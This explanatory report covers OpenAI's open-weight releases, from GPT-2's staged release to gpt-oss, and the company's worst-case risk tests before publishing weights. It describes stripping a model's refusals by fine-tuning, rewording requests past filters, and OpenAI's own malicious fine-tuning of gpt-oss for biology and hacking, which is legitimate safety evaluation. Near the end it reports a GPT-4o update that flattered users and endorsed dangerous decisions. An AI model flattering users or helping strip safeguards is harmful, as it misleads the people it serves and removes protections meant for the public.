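# OpenAI's Plans to Release More Open Models for Safety, and the Debate over Publishing Model Weights

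## What it means to release a model's weights

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. Like its main rivals, Anthropic and Google, it keeps its strongest language models on servers that it controls, and people use them through an app or over the internet. In August 2025 it published two smaller models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first downloadable language models since 2019. In July 2026 it signed an industry letter that backs open models on safety grounds. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether publishing models this way makes AI safer or more dangerous. Such a release consists mainly of a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and most of the disagreement stems from what people can do with that file.

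### What the file holds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through layers that multiply and add, and produces a score for every possible next token. Software uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply by. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, so they store what the model has learned.

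OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical and safety description released with the two models, lists 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers for the larger model. Each token is represented as a list of 2,880 numbers. In every layer, a router selects four of 128 blocks of weights to process the token, so the model uses only about 5.1 billion weights for each token. OpenAI stores most of the weights at just over four bits each, which reduces the file to about 65 gigabytes.

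Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. Anyone can download the resulting weights for free and run the model on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, about what a good laptop has.

### What a download allows and an API does not

An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a model on its developer's machines and get text back. The developer can see both the requests and the responses. A hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own computers sends OpenAI nothing, and OpenAI confirms on its help page that it does not receive or process such users' data. Many users will instead rent the model from a hosting company, which can then see their requests.

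Having the weights also lets researchers study the model's internal activity. Every layer produces intermediate numbers that an API customer normally never sees. Researchers with the weights can record these numbers, change them in the middle of a calculation and see how the answer changes. In a submission to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI (2024) listed academic research on model internals among the benefits it had seen from open releases.

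Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists uses such as minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it without anyone else's consent. Some developers, including OpenAI, sell fine-tuning through an API, but in that case the developer runs the training, keeps the resulting weights and can refuse the job.

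A downloaded copy of a model's weights does not expire, whereas an API customer can use a model only as long as the developer offers it. The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss also lets people modify and redistribute the models, including commercially.

Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that many people can't run large models even when the weights are free to download, because the models need more than ordinary hardware. This is still true of the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the equipment they need, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

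### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call gpt-oss open-source as well, which is a looser term. The "OSS" in its name is the usual abbreviation for open-source software, and Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, headlined its 2025 post *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*

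Open source in the strict sense requires more than publishing the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers don't have to release data they cannot share, but they must fully describe where it came from and how they selected and filtered it.

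gpt-oss meets about half of that standard. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the release of the weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a tool for formatting conversations, and example code for running the models. OpenAI did not release the training code. It disclosed little more about the training data than that they were trillions of tokens of mostly English text, focused on science, programming and general knowledge, and ending in June 2024. That is not enough information to rebuild the models. OpenAI is careful about what it calls them. Its help page answers the question of whether they are open source by saying that the company uses the terms "open models" and "open-weight".

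Like OpenAI, other developers commonly leave out the data information the definition calls for. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied it. Fuller releases exist, mostly from research organisations. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed Pythia from the collective EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2 as examples. He placed Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data.

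How much the missing parts matter depends on what one is worried about. A researcher needs the training text, or at least a proper account of it, to check whether OpenAI's filters really removed hazardous biology, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs only the weights. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argues that policy should focus on access to weights, whatever label a release carries. It treats licence terms as a weak substitute. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

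### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. Other safeguards are part of the service that delivers the model. They include software that screens requests and answers, staff who look for patterns of abuse, usage limits and account bans.

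OpenAI's plans for Astra, a closed model, combine refusal training with monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability Critical, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity as it happens.

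Suppose someone asks a model for help writing malware. If they use an API, a filter may block the request before the model answers, or the model may refuse. If they reword the request until the model complies, the developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account, and can then retrain the model so that the trick stops working for everyone. If they run the same model on their own machine, the only one of these safeguards left is the model's refusal, which they can remove by fine-tuning.

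Anthropic screens requests for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that people who try to get round safeguards still succeed at a high rate, but screening and the ability to close accounts give the company a chance to notice and respond when they do.

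OpenAI's best example comes from its 2024 submission. Together with Microsoft, it had found several state-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, studied their activity and disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been open, the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware and the company would never have known. That seems right, but OpenAI was defending its own business model, and the example leaves open whether the hackers simply moved to another model.

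Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban their accounts, patch the model for all users, or withdraw it. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works and nobody has to switch. People who deploy the model can restore some of the safeguards around it. OpenAI told businesses that they might need to add their own to match the protection in its products, and it later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a written policy. A bank will probably install safeguards like these, but a criminal running the model won't.

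### Between secrecy and full release

Solaiman described release as a gradient with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, and the developer has a harder time controlling the risks. For the question of publishing weights, the main choices are these:

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
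|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or a written description | Yes |
| App or API | Answers to requests, sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Yes |
| Access for chosen outsiders | Closer study or fuller abilities, on agreed terms | Yes, while the weights stay with the developer |
| Staged release | Access that widens in steps, to more people or to larger versions | Yes, except for weights already published |
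| Delayed release | The weights of an older model, after a period behind an API | Until the weights go out |
| Open weights | The weights, at once, for anyone | No |

Keeping weights secret takes work, because they can be leaked or stolen. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI reported that it was adding encryption and stronger protection for the weights of its more capable models, and testing those models in isolated environments.

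Developers can give chosen outsiders different kinds of access to a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Astra's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government. Researchers, however, usually want to examine closely how a model works. "Structured access", a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane, means offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, where the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and cut off access. Özcan and colleagues suggest protected environments in which researchers can experiment on a model without holding the raw weights. For some powerful models, they would also let vetted scientists download the weights, much as the UK Biobank vets those who want its medical data.

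Unlike protected environments, vetted downloads let the recipient pass the file on. Solaiman judged such gating unreliable as a technical barrier, though still of some use, and cited the case of Stable Diffusion. In 2022, Stability AI first offered this image generator as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A company that decides which outsiders may examine its models also keeps a good deal of power over what the public learns about them. The MAIAM proposal would give that decision to regulators.

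In a staged release, the developer tries to learn from each step before taking the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months while it and outside partners looked for signs of misuse. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a variant in which the developer first offers the model through an API, uses that period to find dangerous features and perhaps do more safety training, and releases the weights only if it is confident that little systemic risk remains.

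A longer delay may also give other developers time to catch up. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. A developer that waits a year will therefore probably release a model that other open models have already surpassed. The release would then add much less danger, and somewhat less usefulness, than an earlier one would.

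### A release that nobody can undo

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that released weights cannot all be recalled. One country's decision also affects other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once the weights are released.

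A developer cannot take back published weights, so there is some value in waiting even when a release looks harmless, since the developer can still publish later. But waiting also means that some research doesn't get done and that users stay dependent on a few companies. Permanence is also part of what supporters of open models want, because a laboratory or government that builds on downloaded weights knows that no company can later raise the price, alter the model or switch it off.

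Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to judge the risks, and it is hard to know enough to do so. OpenAI's usual argument for releasing models gradually is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab": nobody can foresee every use or abuse, so a developer should release a model, watch how people use it and correct problems. That plan is workable with an API, but with open weights the developer can watch only a little and correct almost nothing, and other people can add to the model's abilities. OpenAI accepted in 2024 that a proper test must therefore include the changes that a malicious user could feasibly make. The debate over open weights is about whether anyone can predict the harm well enough in advance, and how to weigh it against benefits that are just as hard to forecast.

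## What OpenAI has said and released since 2019

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a plan to release more open models for safety, though some of its executives have come close. In early 2025 they talked about publishing older models, and in 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive, has repeatedly argued against letting a few institutions control AI. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it hoped the models would help safety researchers, but it wrote much more about access, customers and American influence. For most of the time since 2019, it has cited safety as a reason to keep weights private.

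### The statements closest to a plan

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said the company was considering open-sourcing older models that were no longer state of the art. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes his reply: "We'll definitely think about doing more of this." Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* reported that the company had made no final decision. This is about as close as OpenAI has come to a general policy of opening more models. Weil named no models or dates, and his reported remarks did not mention safety.

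OpenAI endorsed the safety argument in July 2026, when it became a late signatory of the industry letter in favour of open models. But supporting open models in general does not commit a company to releasing one of its own.

Altman's other statements in 2026 are about who should have access to AI. In June he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out a plan for what they saw as the company's third phase. They wrote that AI cannot turn out well if a few institutions control most of its capability, according to *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026). They wanted many people, companies, communities and countries to "build, benefit, and hold power". They also repeated their call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development if necessary. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

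In August Altman wrote on X that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", as Benzinga reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026). He was explaining why OpenAI wanted to make Astra generally available, not calling for open weights. General availability meant letting more customers use Astra on OpenAI's servers after further safety work on its hacking abilities. Later that month, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* covered similar worries of his.

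Altman came closer to discussing open models in an interview with Politico, which the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in October (虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访*, 2026). In 2023 he had asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models. He now wanted limits and testing requirements only for frontier models, and opposed licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. He thought society should accept limited, understood harms in exchange for the benefits of AI and for people's autonomy, but should never accept a risk of catastrophe. He also criticised Anthropic by rejecting the idea that one San Francisco laboratory should control the technology and hand out its benefits.

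Such a rule would exempt most open models, which lag behind frontier models, and would let OpenAI publish its own older ones. Neither the rule nor Altman's statements about access would require OpenAI to publish them. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Huxiu, and OpenAI reached them without releasing the weights of the models they use. People who want open weights because they distrust concentrated power would still object that one company controls what all those users get.

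### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI first held back a language model's weights in 2019, with GPT-2. The company introduced the model that February in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary translation, summarisation and question answering without training for those tasks. It had 1.5 billion weights, and the larger gpt-oss model has more than seventy times as many.

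OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. It therefore published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million weights, and kept the training data and training code private. It described this decision as an experiment. A version with 355 million weights followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

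Outside partners studied the model between these steps. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so the last increase in size made the text only slightly more convincing. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

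Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The outcome gives them some support, but it is weaker evidence that the caution was unreasonable in February 2019, when nobody had seen what would happen if such a model were released. "No strong evidence of misuse" is also a weak finding, because OpenAI could not monitor the copies people had downloaded. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, so anyone determined to have it no longer needed to wait for OpenAI.

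### GPT-3 and the move to an API

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. OpenAI kept them private and sold access through an API, giving three reasons in its announcement that June. Selling access would pay for its research, including safety work. The model was so large that few others could afford to run it, so an API would make it available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also cut off people who misused it.

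All three arguments were reasonable in 2020, though the one about size is weaker now that gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor. OpenAI's motives are hard to infer from its choice of an API, because a company that cared only about revenue or only about preventing misuse would have chosen the same. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, its main investor.

OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some models, including CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company mostly moved away from open-source development after GPT-3, and even more so after GPT-4, while still releasing smaller projects. It did not release the weights of the language models it was building its business on.

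### An email about rivals, and an argument about time

On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open source. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of it on his blog. Altman wanted to create and release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on ordinary computers, and to do it soon, before Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that such a release would help discourage others from publishing models of similar power, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

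One could read the first of those benefits as a safety argument, since a company worried about dangerous open models might want fewer of them in circulation. The remark about funding is harder to read that way, because investors have less reason to back a start-up's model if OpenAI gives away one just as good. Altman also didn't mention in this passage what people might do with a downloadable model. This is only one email, and OpenAI didn't release the model he described. Even so, it is better evidence of how the company's leaders thought than a launch announcement would be, because Altman was writing to his own board, not to the public.

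When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published neither the weights nor the model's size. Its technical report cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important as models improved. He also thought everyone would eventually consider it unwise to open-source very powerful AI.

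Altman sounded more relaxed when he visited the Technical University of Munich in 2023. The Decoder reported that he called the progress of open-source AI "really good" for the moment, though he expected that people would have to think differently about it once models passed a certain threshold of performance. He also believed that commercial models were pulling further ahead of open ones, and that this was useful for safety. If the most capable models are available only through an API for some time before anyone can download their equal, developers can use that time to find and prepare for the dangers.

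The argument holds only while the lead lasts, and only if the leading companies use the time to work on safety. It also gives no permanent reason to keep a particular model closed, because once a comparable open model exists, withholding the older weights provides no more time.

In its March 2024 submission to NTIA, which also described catching the state-linked hackers, OpenAI concluded that the United States needed both open and closed releases, and that developers should test a model before publishing it. OpenAI could therefore publish a model that passed such tests and still argue for keeping stronger ones closed.

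### The change of course in 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. R1 came close to o1, the best reasoning model that OpenAI then sold. Eleven days later, in the Reddit session where Weil talked about older models, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would release weights too. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that releasing weights wasn't the company's highest priority. In the same session he conceded that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

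Within two months, releasing an open model had become a priority. On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities in the coming months. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reported that the company would first ask developers how to make the model useful.

Altman promised that OpenAI would evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework like any other and then "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*. He also promised that OpenAI would not bar services with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model. The Decoder noted that this was a dig at Meta, whose Llama licence contained such a limit.

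At the TED conference in April, Altman said that the model would be more capable than any open model then available. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Confirms Planning Open Source AI Model* reports that he expected some people to use it in ways that others would dislike, but still thought highly capable open models were important. He said the policy had changed because people now understood the risks of AI better.

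That may be part of the explanation, but the timing fits competition better. Altman conceded that OpenAI had been wrong less than two weeks after R1 appeared, and the understanding of AI risk had changed little in that time. OpenAI's later tests of gpt-oss can't explain his change of mind either, because it had announced the model before it had any results. The tests do help explain why it went ahead with the release, since OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the findings had informed that decision.

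The model came out later than planned, after two delays. In June, Altman moved the release to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. In July, when the company was about to launch the model, he postponed it indefinitely for further safety tests, as Phillips reported in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. Altman wanted to review high-risk areas first and pointed out that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The timing was awkward, since Chinese companies were releasing strong open models and OpenAI had been promising its own since March. The July delay suggests that safety affected when OpenAI released the model, even if something else had led it to plan one.

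OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The smaller model has 21 billion weights in 24 layers and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Both models handle only text, and users can choose how much the models reason before answering. By OpenAI's measurements, the larger model came close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that it had been selling since April, and the smaller one performed about as well as the older o3-mini. The Apache 2.0 licence sets no limit on the number of users, as Altman had promised. It is less clear whether his TED forecast came true, because OpenAI wrote at launch that the models outperformed open models of similar size, not that they were the best available.

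Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT. OpenAI had therefore given away something close to a product it was about to retire. Weil had described publishing old models, but the company trained new ones for this release. Even so, the commercial sacrifice was similarly small, and the best models stayed closed.

### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

OpenAI's stated reasons for the release fall roughly into safety, access, commerce and competition with China.

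Safety is the least prominent of them. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it hoped the models would "help accelerate safety training and alignment research across the industry". To that end, it did not directly train the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, because training a model to make its reasoning look good may teach it to hide misbehaviour. It invited researchers to build their own systems for monitoring that reasoning. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models, and promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on what they found.

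Those are real contributions, and a closed release would not have allowed outsiders to do as much. But most of what OpenAI wrote about safety in the announcement was about making the release safe enough to go ahead, not about how releasing the models would make AI safer. The same day, OpenAI published a policy case for the release. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) does not give AI safety as a reason, and it mentions security only because some governments and institutions cannot send their data to an outside cloud service.

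OpenAI stressed access most among its reasons for the release, which it presented as part of an effort to make AI "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few". It wanted to reach small organisations, people in poorer countries, charities that its nonprofit supports, and governments that need to keep data inside their borders. The terms of the release fit this aim, since anyone can use the models without paying or asking permission.

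Some of the same features make commercial sense. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said in remarks Willison quoted on 1 April 2025 that start-ups and developers had been asking for models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use with full control of their data. A bank that cannot send customer records to OpenAI won't buy API access for that work, so OpenAI loses little by giving the bank a model and may sell it something else. Before the launch, OpenAI was working with the telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and the research centre AI Sweden on such uses.

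OpenAI also designed gpt-oss to work alongside its paid products. It made the models compatible with one of its APIs, and recommended its hosted models to developers who wanted images, built-in tools or easy integration with its platform. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) in April that DeepSeek was probably not the only reason for the change of policy, and that customer demand had played a part. They also pointed to OpenAI's shrinking lead. A company loses fewer sales by giving away a model when rivals already give away models nearly as good as its own. Altman's 2022 email adds a less friendly commercial motive, since he recognized that a free model could make things harder for competitors. Nothing public shows whether he still thought so in 2025.

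OpenAI was open about wanting to compete with China, though in its policy case it referred to "autocratic AI" without naming the country. It wanted other governments to build on what it called "US-led rails", and expected the models to win over "swing states", countries that might otherwise choose a rival's technology. It compared the models to Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. If enough developers build tools for the same model, it becomes more attractive to other developers, and the country it comes from gains influence. On launch day, Altman told the press he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States", Fortune (2025) reported.

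This argument also had a political audience. The White House had just published an AI Action Plan that favoured American open-weight models, and OpenAI wrote that it had designed its own to fit that policy. OpenAI therefore had good reason to emphasise China whether or not China had persuaded it. But the events of January 2025 suggest that the worry was genuine, because DeepSeek succeeded before OpenAI changed its policy, and OpenAI's executives discussed both in the same session.

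The evidence therefore best supports commerce and competition with China as causes of the release. Both explain why OpenAI changed its mind when it did, and the commercial motive appears in a private email as well as in public statements. OpenAI's belief in wide access may be just as sincere, but it can't explain the timing, because OpenAI professed it throughout the years when it kept its language models closed. Safety mattered mainly as a condition the models had to meet before release.

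### No general successor so far

OpenAI does not seem to have followed gpt-oss with another general-purpose open model. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a policy, made by further training the two gpt-oss models. Late that year it also published small experimental models for research on how language models work internally.

OpenAI's releases page listed nine items between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6, several members of the GPT-6 family, a voice model and an image model. OpenAI described none of them as open-weight. In August 2026, it reported speed tests of Jalapeño, a chip it had designed, running gpt-oss-120b, which was then a year old (OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*). That model was evidently still OpenAI's standard open model, though the company could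 have been preparing a newer one.

People have been asking for a successor. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a May 2026 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user proposed a model with 48 billion weights, trained on GPT-5.5's answers, and listed the languages it should support. Such requests are not evidence of a plan, although people have sometimes mistaken them for one.

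Some GPT-4o users have asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Many of those users were deeply attached to it, and the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) covered their campaign in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Nearly 24,000 people had signed a petition to keep the model available, but only 472 had signed a separate petition asking OpenAI to publish the weights under a non-commercial research licence. Most supporters probably wanted to keep chatting with GPT-4o and cared less about having a copy.

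In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence. It based its case on OpenAI's own safety assessment, which had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. In October another campaigner asked for only the weights of retired models, and said OpenAI could keep its training data and methods private.

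The coalition has a point. GPT-4o is well behind the frontier, and it is the kind of model that Weil said OpenAI might open. By Altman's argument about licensing, regulators should leave it alone. But OpenAI gave it the low ratings in 2024, when it meant to keep the model on its own servers. Those ratings don't show what someone could make GPT-4o do after fine-tuning it, which OpenAI set out to measure for gpt-oss before releasing it.

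Those ratings don't cover whether GPT-4o flatters or manipulates users. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter users and agree even with plainly dangerous decisions. That November, seven lawsuits alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the April update if it had published that version's weights, but it has not said whether this is why it keeps GPT-4o closed. QbitAI reported that, as of October 2026, OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners.

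## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case before release

Developers have often tested open-weight models as released, by asking for dangerous help and reporting how often the model refuses. This is informative for a model behind an API, because customers use the same model the testers did. But someone who downloads the weights can change the model before using it, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how the changed model will behave.

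*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that accompanied gpt-oss, includes a test made up of long-form questions about making biological weapons. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

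### Playing the attacker

OpenAI calls its alternative malicious fine-tuning. Before release, the developer trains its own model, trying to make it as dangerous as it can, then measures how dangerous it has become. If that version falls short of a dangerous level, an attacker with less skill and money probably can't reach that level either.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of general ability. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the same for gpt-oss. OpenAI then tried to make one version better at biology and another better at hacking, and let both use tools such as a web browser.

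OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It altered the models using in-house training methods that few attackers could match. The company kept these versions private and published only an outline of the method.

The Preparedness Framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, including work on improving itself. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for this risk because it judged that gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that a little extra training would not change that.

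### The biology results

OpenAI's main comparison was with o3, a closed model that it had rated below High, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. It also compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues report these results for the altered gpt-oss on OpenAI's four main biology tests:

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss and the experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
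|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

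The altered model contained a great deal of biology knowledge but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness matters because a novice with good written instructions still has to get the experiments to work. gpt-oss also handles only text, so it can't process a photograph of a failed culture.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but would not significantly advance it.

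OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models it was compared with. An attacker could probably have made those models stronger than they appeared, so the comparison erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

### The hacking results

To test cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, further training improved gpt-oss only slightly, and the gain could have been chance. OpenAI reported that the altered model scored three percentage points below o3.

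OpenAI also tried the models on five small simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps. No model completed any of them unaided. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but expected that a security professional could solve all five.

The training helped less in hacking than in biology, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The model usually didn't try it, and found something useful only 4% of the time. Many of its failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches.

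Other methods, such as having the model choose between several possible next steps, added four points at most. An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues noted that this many attempts might be practical for someone searching public source code for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

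### From scores to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of an entirely new kind of threat.

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity | What OpenAI requires |
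|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process of making a threat without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |

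Publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment, even if OpenAI has already approved the model for its own servers. That assessment should include tests of fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the gpt-oss results and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI can argue that it is safe to release because it reliably refuses harmful requests, because monitoring will catch misuse in time, or because only trustworthy people can use it. None of these arguments works well once anyone can download the model and alter it. The framework does not explicitly forbid publishing the weights of a High model, but in practice OpenAI probably can't do so until someone develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

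### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. It added training material on finding errors in lab procedures, updated a virology test and reported more clearly whether a model had refused a task or failed at it. It also created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

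OpenAI turned down a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA, which a reviewer considered an imperfect measure of real laboratory work, because it said the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided. METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the result on that test could help decide whether a model counted as High. o3 later fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench too, which gave the ProtocolQA result some independent support.

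OpenAI also rejected a reviewer's suggestion to estimate how well an attacker could do by combining models, using a stronger closed model for every step it will help with and gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, because most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the estimate would reveal little. That is a fair point about the tests, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question.

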